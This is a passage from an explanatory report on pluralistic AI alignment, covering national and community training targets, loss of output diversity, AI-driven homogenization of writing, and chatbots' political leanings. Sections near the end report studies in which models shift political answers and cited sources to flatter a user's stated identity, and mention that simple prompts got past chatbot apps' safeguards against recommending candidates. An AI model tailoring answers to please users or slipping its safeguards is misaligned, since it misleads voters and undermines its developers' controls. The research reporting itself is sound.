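People also noticed the difference in a blind comparison, where evaluators from India, Brazil and Japan had a 66% chance of picking the tuned model's answer over the original model's as more typical of their country's values. The result was clear in India and Japan but not statistically significant in Brazil. One Indian evaluator called a suggestion to organise a family reunion through a WhatsApp group "quintessentially Indian". However, the team used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, which makes a difference easier to see. The analysis also covered which answer evaluators found typical of their country,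 not which one they wanted. One Japanese evaluator, for example, wrote that Japanese society prizes harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression.

The tuned models also still differed from one another much less than the five countries do. On average, the real scores of two countries differed by 0.494 points per dimension, but the scores of two tuned models differed by only 0.089, so tuning preserved about 18% of the variation between countries. Training the models to imitate the preferred replies, without the rejected ones, preserved up to 30%, so the data contained more variation than preference tuning had reproduced.

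After tuning, the Indian model was still 0.943 points from India's scores on average, nearly twice the typical distance between two of the countries. Some of this gap may come from comparing a machine's marks for written advice with managers' answers to a questionnaire. Even so, a ministry that bought such a model as a national alternative would be getting the original model with a slight local adjustment. The tuning also relied on a few large developers' products to represent the group's views, since models from OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek wrote the training examples and an OpenAI model marked the results. That is a problem for anyone who supports group targets as a check on developers' power.

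### Training for communities

A nation contains people who agree on little, so smaller communities may be better targets for alignment. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) recommends them as a middle course. It argues that training for all of humanity marginalises minority norms, while training for each individual is expensive and runs short of data. A community can pool its members' judgments and still have norms of its own.

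To find out whether models understand such norms, Lin and Wei built a test from 6,919 Reddit communities. Given a description of a community, a post and about four replies, a model had to pick the reply the community liked best. They tested 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The best, DeepSeek-V3, chose correctly about 40% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for guessing. Larger models tended to do better, but all the models did worse on communities with few subscribers, which a general model is most likely to neglect.

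In another task, models had to name the community from a post, the replies and the pattern of votes. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time. It kept 92% of that accuracy without the votes, so it was mostly recognising topics and vocabulary. A model can evidently imitate how a community talks without capturing its values, and members might mistake the imitation for an understanding of those values. The votes are also an imperfect guide, because Reddit publishes only the balance of votes for and against each reply, so Lin and Wei had to estimate the separate counts.

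### Group labels and individual people

Even a model that perfectly captured a group's average could misjudge most of the group's members. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, measured how much demographic labels reveal. They turned the World Values Survey answers of about 93,000 people into plain statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". They tested how well GPT-4o could predict 800 people's answers to questions it had not seen, given different information about each person. For comparison, they made predictions by simple counting.

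| Basis for predicting a person's answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with demographic details only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o with 50 of the person's value statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o with 200 of the person's value statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |

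Demographic details helped GPT-4o, but assuming that everyone agrees with the world's majority would have worked better. GPT-4o also used the value statements poorly, so part of the failure was due to the model itself. The last row shows that people's answers follow patterns. The useful groups are people who think alike, and they may not share an age, a sex or a country.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, found the same weakness when models give advice. They used the profiles of 152 Americans who had completed a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as security, achievement and care for others, and measured how closely the values in a model's advice followed each person's own ranking. Giving the model each person's age, gender, party and ethnicity barely changed the correlation, which was 0.133 with this information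 and 0.131 without it. Supplying the complete profile raised it to 0.292. Their best method raised it to 0.522 by picking out the two values that mattered most to the person in the situation, then combining a prompt about those values with adapters trained to express them.

Another language model scored the values in the advice. Human readers checked a simpler version that used only the prompt and saw a much smaller effect, a rise of 0.19 points on a six-point scale for the chosen values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that a profile of someone's values is sensitive information, and that advice which fits those values is likely to be more persuasive. A company or campaign could use the same profile to manipulate the person.

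Labels also make stereotyping more likely. Elle found that reward models can favour stereotyped answers, though the stereotypes vary by model. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) recommends testing whether a model reproduces the whole spread of opinion within a group, because a model that gives only the typical answer can caricature the group.

This objection is decisive against a system that infers that a user is Black, elderly or Malaysian and adjusts its advice to suit. It has less force when people choose a tool themselves. A Catholic who opens a Catholic study assistant has not been stereotyped, because she asked for Catholic teaching and can disagree with it. So the case for group targets is stronger for traditions and associations that people knowingly consult than for demographic categories. Countries are a difficult middle case, since few people choose their nationality but many want public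 services to respect local customs.

### Dissenters inside the group

Choosing a tradition does not settle who gets to define it. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin raised this problem for group rights in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999). She argued that many cultural rules concern marriage, children and the home, so a state that gives a group more power over its own affairs often gives men more power over women. The people who speak for such groups are usually older men, so Okin thought that women, and young women in particular, had to take part in any negotiation over a group's rights. Political theorists call people in their position internal minorities, or minorities within minorities.

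The same thing can happen in training. Agarwal and colleagues sampled 100 people from each country, including women and dissenters, but they aimed to match the country's average, and preference tuning can magnify the majority's views. They also did not filter out values they disliked. If a respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, the data includes advice that defends this view.

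The tuned models barely changed on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the original model's safety training may have limited the change. If so, alignment to the common target protected women from a model that faithfully reflected the group's views. Better tuning to the group would weaken that protection unless developers decided to keep it.

Chandran Kukathas, another political philosopher, answered this kind of worry in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992). He holds that a group's authority comes from its members' willingness to stay, so outsiders should leave even illiberal groups alone as long as members are free to go. He adds that this freedom means little without a wider society that will take them in. Okin replied in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. Girls in some communities get little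 schooling, marry early and grow up unable to imagine another life. A right to leave also does nothing for members who want to stay and change the rules.

Kukathas's answer works better for software than for communities, because people can switch assistants without losing their family or home. But this depends on who chose the assistant. A pupil cannot replace the one her school provides, and a citizen may have no alternative to the one her government uses. A woman who asks her community's assistant whether she may leave a violent husband also needs to know that other assistants would answer differently. Group models are therefore easiest to defend where a general assistant remains available and users can see from the group's own model that its answers reflect one tradition. Developers can also build some protections into every group's model.

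## Does a common target reduce diversity?

Critics often say that a common target will make everything the same. This complaint combines three claims: that models may give less varied answers, that the people who use them may write alike and have similar ideas, and that those people may come to share the same values. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third. One can happen without the others, since a novelist can ask a repetitive model for a plot and ignore the suggestion, and two colleagues whose emails sound identical may vote for different parties.

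### How 60% of raters can become 98% of answers

If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, preference tuning can make a model give A instead of B almost every time. The size of the effect depends on the model's original odds of giving A instead of B and on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The fitted reward gap between the two answers is ln(0.6/0.4), or ln(1.5), so training multiplies the original odds by 1.5^(1/β).

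| β | Odds of A multiplied by | Share of A if the model began at 50% | Share of A if the model began at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 87% |

These figures are calculated rather than measured on a model. The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, the reward model matches the raters perfectly, and training continues until it reaches the ideal solution. A developer may stop sooner, and real reward models make mistakes.

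The last column shows a different distortion. Even with β at 1, a model that rarely gave A at the start still rarely gives it, whatever the raters prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that the penalty passes on the starting model's tendencies even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. With no penalty, a 51% majority is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time. The paper calls the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse".

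Their remedy replaces the penalty with a term that rewards varied answers. In the ideal solution, a 60/40 split among raters produces a 60/40 split in the model's answers, whichever answers it favored before tuning. In two small models, a practical version of this method reduced the mismatch between the models' answers and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41% compared with standard tuning.

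The same arithmetic applies when each group has its own target. Take two equally large groups, and suppose that 80% of one and 40% of the other prefer A, which makes 60% overall. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, a model tuned on everyone's judgments gives A about 98% of the time. Two separate models give A almost always to the first group and about 2% of the time to the second. A and B are then about equally common across the population, but each group's minority preference has nearly vanished from its own model. Group targets protect disagreement between the groups that a developer decides to separate, though even this protection can be weak in practice. PLURAL's national models preserved only about 18% of the variation between their countries.

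### Measured narrowing after tuning

In an early study from 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to international survey questions, before and after tuning, with those of the public in several countries. They used a distance that is 0 when a model and a public give each answer in the same proportions. Tuning increased the distance from American opinion from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B, and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's Llama 2 13B. By the same measure, the American and Japanese publics were only 0.26 apart. The tuned models also concentrated on fewer answers.

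GPT-3 was a partial exception. Its tuned and untuned versions were almost equally far from American opinion, and on a personality questionnaire the tuned version's answers were closer to people's. Sorensen and colleagues advised caution about this result because they could not confirm how OpenAI had made the two versions. All these models are now old, and people do not usually ask chatbots to choose from a list of survey answers.

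*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used more ordinary requests. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose the best of four answers. The researchers had selected three of the answers to differ in values. For some prompts, one answer was traditional, one secular and one balanced. For others, the answers contrasted self-expression with economic and physical security, which the researchers call survival values. The fourth answer was a Llama model's default reply.

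Next, 21 models answered the same prompts freely, and another language model judged which values their answers expressed. People's values varied widely around the balanced middle in every country. The models' English answers almost all combined secular values with self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preference scores. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

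The study probably overstates how much more people vary than models. Each person's two scores were based on about 14 prompts on average, while each model's were based on all 42 prompts about these values, so chance spread the people's scores more widely. The researchers had also deliberately varied the answers that participants chose from. But neither problem explains why all 21 models' scores fell in the same corner.

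This uniformity also limits what developers can learn from raters. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, but if every reply is secular, they can only indicate which secular reply they like best. The team tested this with PRISM, an existing dataset in which people from varied backgrounds compared answers from 21 models. Four standard methods of adapting a model worked poorly for teaching it traditional or survival values from PRISM's answers.

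When the researchers asked one model for "four responses that represent diverse values", the share of sets that included a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and all four methods worked much better. They used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons. A common target learned from ordinary comparisons may therefore be narrower than the views of the people who made the comparisons. Tuning on one group's judgments would have the same problem if the group's members saw the same uniform answers.

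### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for repetition in answers to 100 open-ended requests that users had made to chatbots. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. To compare two answers, they used software that converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, and calculated a similarity score with a maximum of 1.

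When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both replied "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) argues that these scores are less striking than they look. The original study compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are typically about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score far higher, because they share a subject and vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with different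 ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the repetition is real but smaller than it first appeared.

The two teams also disagree about the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters of answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant idea followed by many rare ones. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90% compared time to a river and 3% to weaving. Of the answers from 15 newer Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 81% used the river. The models still show little originality here, but they can produce other metaphors without special instructions.

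Neither team knows how often people would choose the river. Rivers are among the oldest metaphors for time, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some human answers online to three prompts but did not use them as a baseline, because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. So there is good evidence that models repeat themselves and one another on open-ended requests, but not that they are more repetitive than people. The surveys on values include people, so the case that models are narrower than people is stronger there.

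Similarity scores can also penalise a good common target. If an assistant set out the same three positions on car-free streets every time, its answers would score as extremely repetitive, even though each user would see more views than if it picked one position at random.

### Is the target responsible?

None of these studies compared a model tuned to a common target with otherwise identical models tuned to group targets, so they cannot show that the common target caused the narrowing. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause but list several possibilities, including alignment, similar training data, and training on text generated by other models.

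*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the best evidence on the role of data. The researchers studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developer released copies from each stage of training. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through the same sequence of imitation, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, but on different data. The researchers had each copy answer prompts from 15 kinds of task, 16 times each, and measured how much the answers varied in meaning.

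| Version | Change at imitation | Change at preference tuning | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

The Think version lost most of the untuned model's variety while learning to imitate reasoning written by just two other models, before any preference tuning. The Instruct version learned from more sources and lost less at that stage. Several other versions skipped both imitation and preference tuning and kept 93% of the untuned model's variety on average, but they were less polished. A language model judged their stories better than the untuned model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for Think and Instruct.

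The comparison is imperfect because Instruct began from a copy of Think that had already lost variety, and it covers only one family of fairly small models. It shows that a model can lose most of its variety without anyone pooling the public's values, but it doesn't rule out some further loss from pooling.

Reward models may add to the loss of diversity. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models' scores matched people's average ratings less closely when several answers were about equally good, or when people disagreed. If a reward model scores one answer well above others that people like about as much, it encourages training to favour that answer.

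Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it does no harm. An untuned Olmo model solves a school mathematics problem on 56% of attempts, and the finished Think model on 93%. To estimate how much of the lost variety was wrong answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. The decline was still 38% as large on a programming test and 83% as large on a test of following instructions, so most of the loss on the second test was a narrowing among good answers.

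Less variety is fine on a question like whether the Moon landing was real, because everyone should get the same answer. But Think's answers became 78% less varied on PRISM's prompts about values and contested topics, where there is no answer key for separating mistakes from legitimate views.

### Can one model show a range?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot restore variety just by changing how they use a finished model, but their main test was to switch off Think's step-by-step reasoning, which recovered almost nothing. Asking directly for different answers works better. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one model instructed to represent diverse values produced better training data than 21 models did with ordinary answers.

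Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their requests for metaphors across 12 subjects and 15 models. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But more answers were unclassifiable, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

A prompt can also draw out the views of particular groups. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B generate answers a group might give to survey questions by searching for a set that fitted together. They then gave the model those answers as examples and asked it to predict the group's most common answer to other questions. Its predictions were right for 71.7% of questions about countries and 81.9% of questions about American political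 groups, about as accurate as when the examples came from the real surveys. Compared with simply naming the group, the method improved predictions substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve them significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and made them worse for Brazil. Because it predicts only a country's most common answer, it can also miss disagreement within the country.

A model can be trained directly to reproduce that disagreement. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tuned a very small Llama model to give survey answers in the same proportions as Americans do. On new questions, its average distance from the public's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. But when Jo tuned the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it lost its ability to write creatively. This is one small workshop study, and larger models may not have the same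 problem.

A single model can therefore produce a much wider range of answers than it usually gives. This weakens the argument that diversity requires separate models, but most of these methods work only if someone asks for that range. People can't ask for it when an email program finishes their sentences, so the developer's default matters most there.

### Do people write and think alike?

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested that kind of writing aid in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online and randomly assigned them to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The suggestions were at most ten words long and appeared as grey text that writers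 could accept with one key.

GPT-4o often suggested pizza or sushi as the favourite food and Christmas as the favourite festival, although it had no instruction to be Western. It did adapt when a writer had already mentioned something Indian. Suggestions made up an average of 53% of the text for Indians, who relied on them more, and 42% for Americans. Indians also had to modify suggestions more often.

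GPT-4o's suggestions made Indians' essays more like Americans' in both style and subject. Some Indian writers described their own food and festivals as if explaining them to a Western outsider. This is good evidence that a shared default can change what people write, but weaker evidence about how they think, because GPT-4o wrote about half the text, which made some similarity inevitable. The researchers did not ask participants to write again without suggestions, so the study doesn't show whether the change lasted.

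Agarwal and colleagues also report that the suggestions made essays by people from the same culture more alike. An Indian version of the tool might therefore suggest Diwali to everyone instead of Christmas. The experiment did not include such a version, which would have helped separate the effect of Western defaults from the effect of everyone using the same tool.

Padmakumar and He tested the effect of feedback tuning in an earlier experiment, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024). People wrote argumentative essays with GPT-3, with InstructGPT (which, unlike GPT-3, had been tuned on feedback) or without help. InstructGPT made different people's essays more similar, but GPT-3 did not. Most of the effect came from the text that InstructGPT contributed, and the parts people wrote themselves did not become less varied.

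Ideas can spread further than borrowed sentences, because people may build on a suggestion in their own words. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) found that different people's ideas were more alike when they brainstormed with ChatGPT than when they used another creativity aid. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found a similar pattern in story writing. Readers rated stories as more creative when the writers could get ideas from AI, especially if the writers were less creative to begin with. Each writer therefore had a good reason to accept the help, even though it made the stories more alike.

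The results are mixed. Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, showed more than 800 people examples from ChatGPT or from earlier participants before asking for an idea of their own. Each person's idea could then become an example for later participants. Seeing many AI examples made the group's ideas more diverse, but no more creative. A plausible reason is that people treated the examples as one source among several, instead of having a model help with their own draft. The way people use a model may therefore affect diversity as much as the variety of its answers does.

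### Do people's values narrow?

A model can change people's opinions without making them more alike. If it moves everyone the same distance in the same direction, the average opinion changes but the spread does not. If it draws everyone a tenth of the way towards one position, the spread shrinks by a tenth. Evidence that AI is persuasive is therefore not enough to show that people's values are becoming less diverse.

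Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with a language model that favoured one side of a policy issue shifted people's own views. In another experiment they cite, short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most people would welcome this convergence because it brings beliefs closer to the facts. It would be harder to defend using the same influence to settle how people should grieve or how much they owe their parents. Chatbots that nudge users towards moderate views could also narrow the range of opinion, if the effect persists.

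Tomašev and colleagues simulated a different danger, that AI assistants could hold people to outdated values. Each simulated person has an assistant that learns their values gradually, so its picture of them is slightly out of date and it pulls them back towards what they used to believe. This does not pull everyone towards the same values. People in the simulation also move towards the average of those around them, and strong social influence can erase differences between subcultures even without a common target. A simulation of a common target would need every assistant to pull towards the same position.

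If each group had its own target and its assistant drew members towards the group's average, people would become more like others in their group, but the distance between groups would stay the same. This would preserve diversity in the population but make each group more uniform.

### A test that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether the target itself matters by tuning copies of one untuned model and varying one feature at a time. Some copies would learn from everyone's judgments and others from a single group's, with the same total number of judgments in each arrangement. Within each arrangement, researchers would compare standard tuning with the method Xiao and colleagues propose, and ordinary candidate answers with deliberately varied ones.

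If the pooled model gave less varied answers than the group models taken together, even though all were trained with the same method and candidate answers, the common target would be responsible. If both lost the same amount of variety and regained it under the new method, the cause would be standard tuning. If they regained it when raters saw more varied answers, that would suggest the data was the cause. Researchers would need to measure variety within groups as well as between them, and keep questions of fact separate from questions of value.

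The next step would be to assign people at random to use these models for several months, then compare their values and what they write without help. Some participants would have to use no AI at all. Schaeffer and colleagues found when they collected answers online that it is already difficult to be sure people's answers are their own.

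## How far today's AI systems differ by maker and by user

Models from rival companies use the same metaphors, and most lean the same way on policy questions. But they can split sharply when a researcher makes them choose a candidate, and some give conservatives and liberals different answers.

### Most systems lean left on policy

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results.

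| System | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers, and Claude in 57%. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya on Christian values and conservative principles, yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, gave more right-leaning answers than any other system, but still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

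The systems therefore differed mainly in how often they gave both sides. A conservative who switched from ChatGPT to Arya would have received fewer one-sided progressive answers, but rarely a one-sided conservative one.

The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the test conflicted with scientific consensus or human rights, so giving both sides could create false balance. Gemini was the only system to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory. The death penalty is a fairer test of one-sidedness because most Americans have supported it for decades. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against it. Americans of both parties also perceive a left slant in many chatbot answers, according to Stanford's business school.

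Arya looked much more conservative when it had to pick from a list. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in late 2025. When a chatbot refused to answer, the researchers told it up to five times to choose one of the options. One quiz placed Arya in its most right-wing category, "faith and flag conservative". But when the researchers asked each question three times, Arya's answers to 42.5% of them were inconsistent.

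Grok had moved clearly to the right on one quiz since an earlier test, but it still scored as an "establishment liberal" on the other. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited a handful of conservative outlets but still scored as left-wing on both quizzes, so its makers had apparently changed its sources more than its opinions.

A system's apparent politics therefore depends partly on the test. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites research in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 Swiss referendums. The testing site Vetto scored five models for neutrality over conversations of 26 to 30 messages. Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 finished in the same order as in the *Post*'s test, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most balanced system in the *Post*'s test, came last. The ranking is weak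 evidence because Vetto used its own benchmark and had other AI models do the judging. Still, a system that gives a balanced single answer may not stay neutral when a user keeps pressing.

### Why Grok chose Republicans and GPT chose Democrats

Two models differed much more starkly in October 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The two models chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

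Neither model simply followed local opinion. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

Part of the contrast comes from Convovo's prompt, which told the models, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Under that instruction, a model that slightly prefers every Democrat will name a Democrat just as often as a model that finds every Republican unacceptable. The 97% figure therefore shows that GPT's preference was consistent, but not how strong it was. The low rate of agreement adds little information, because two models with these records could have agreed in at most about 11% of races.

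Web search accounts for another part, at least for Grok. Its answers drew on X, Musk's social network, 41% of the time and on a Christian conservative voter guide 39% of the time. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT also searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

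Parikh then turned off web search for a sample of 30 races. GPT still chose Democrats in 24 races and a Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. He concluded that GPT's preference was already in the model, whereas Grok's depended on what it searched for and found. The sample was small, but Grok's responses changed a lot without web search.

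Hidden instructions may also have contributed. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens, or fragments of text, that the researchers could neither see nor remove. These factors may help explain why Grok leaned left in the *Post*'s test but favoured Republicans in Convovo's, which also used a later version of the model.

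A remaining limitation is that Convovo tested the models through their APIs, the connections software developers use to send requests to a model. Consumer apps add their own instructions and filters, and the ChatGPT and Grok apps both declined to recommend a candidate when Convovo first asked the same question. OpenAI objected that the API does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get past the apps' safeguards and produce largely the same recommendations. A voter would still have to use such prompts deliberately.

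Anthropic made a similar objection to a different study, which found that Claude often gave wrong information about voting. Those researchers found that Claude's answers through the API were comparable to its answers on the web, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The interface may therefore matter much more for a request to pick a candidate than for a question about registration deadlines.

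### Differences between countries and languages

*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models from the United States, Europe, China and the United Arab Emirates to describe 3,991 political figures. The researchers then gave each model its own descriptions and asked how favourably they portrayed the person. They ran the experiment in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish.

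Western models tended to portray figures associated with human rights and inclusion more favourably. Chinese models portrayed figures associated with state stability and economic control more favourably, and people China regards as dissidents more harshly. Models from the same country also differed. For example, Google's Gemini portrayed progressive and environmentalist figures more favourably, while Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism.

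Because each model rated its own descriptions, some of the differences may come from the ratings rather than the descriptions. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says the effects may be relatively small in isolation. The method still has an advantage over quizzes, because people do ask chatbots who a politician was.

The same system can respond differently depending on the language of the question. Buyl and colleagues found that the same model often leaned differently in Chinese and in English. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. People using the same product in Russian and in English could therefore conclude that it had quite different rules about politics.

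These national differences may produce more fragmentation than the American ones do, because they affect even people who do not seek out like-minded AI. The answers people get depend largely on their language and the products available in their country. Governments can also shape those answers directly, as China does by requiring generated content to uphold "core socialist values".

### When the user states a political identity

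The *Post* and Brookings tested how chatbots answer when they have no information about the user's politics. The results can change when they do. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the 500 questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans in a large set of American opinion polls. They compared the models' answers with those of each party's supporters.

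| What the question revealed about the asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The ranges cover the six models. A single sentence identifying the asker as a conservative Republican moved every model to the Republican side on most questions. A sentence identifying the asker as a progressive Democrat had a much smaller effect.

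Törnberg and Schimmel think this is because the models by default treat an anonymous asker as someone who wants left-leaning answers. When they asked the models who was probably asking, 94% of responses named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked what that person wanted to hear, 75% of responses were the option that Democrats favour. Telling the models that an academic was asking changed their answers very little, which fits this explanation. But Törnberg and Schimmel caution that a model's account of its reasons may not match what drives its answers.

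Some of the imbalance must also arise because a model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions cannot move much further left. The wording is also ambiguous. A model could take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" as a request to answer in the role of a conservative Republican, in which case it was following an instruction rather than flattering the user.

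### When politics comes up in conversation

Timoneda avoided that ambiguity by using scripted users in 7,500 conversations with six systems. Each user revealed an opinion in small talk, asked a political question, pressed twice for a direct answer and then asked the system to guess their politics. Timoneda assigned the opinions at random, so any systematic difference in the answers came from what the user had revealed.

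The systems handled abortion in very different ways:

- GPT-5.5 took a position with most users and moved towards whichever side the user was on.
- Grok 4.3 moved towards conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.
- Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of conversations with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else. It did not move towards the conservatives' views.
- Gemma 4, an open model from Google, declined to take a position with anyone.

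Five of the six systems kept the same position on whether climate change is real and serious, and on whether Nazism was wrong, whoever was asking. Grok shifted the most towards the views of climate sceptics. All six agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, so a system that did not adapt to the user on abortion was still able to adapt. Grok also adjusted its answers on gun control to suit users who had revealed only their views on abortion.

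A test that reports one average score per system would miss most of this variation. Suppose answers about abortion are scored from 0 (ban all abortions) to 10 (allow all of them). A system that answers 9 to liberals and 1 to conservatives averages 5, the same as a system that gives everyone a balanced answer, even though the first shows fragmentation within a single product.

Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it sets out both sides without choosing one. A supporter of Rozado's restrained common target would therefore see Gemma's record on abortion as a success. Claude's record is harder to defend on that view, because restraint on contested values should apply to everyone equally.

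GPT-5.5 also differed from the pattern that Törnberg and Schimmel found, since it moved towards liberals as well as conservatives. They tested older models, and used multiple-choice questions and party labels instead of opinions in conversation, so either the models or the method could explain the difference. Findings about one version of a system may not hold for the next. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

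### When the system remembers

Chatbots increasingly keep notes from earlier conversations, so a user who mentions her politics once may get different answers months later. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested how such notes affect the sources that six models cite. The models answered questions about the midterms 3,000 times, with the same search results regardless of what was in the notes.

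The models' citations moved towards right-leaning sources when a note described the user as a Republican or as distrustful of mainstream media. The note about distrust also increased citations of sources that presented misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 percentage points, though the effect varied a good deal between models. A note that the user preferred a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited.

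The last result is mostly good service, because the user had asked for that publisher. But a user doesn't ask for Republican sources just by being a Republican. Someone who asks when early voting ends, or what a candidate said about tariffs, may want the most reliable source available, whatever her party.

Hagar kept the search results constant, which showed that the models themselves were choosing differently. In a real product, a remembered identity could also change what the system searches for, as Grok's and GPT's different search habits suggest. But Hagar used an open-source research setup, and commercial products have their own rules about what to remember and when to use it.

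### What ordinary users probably encounter

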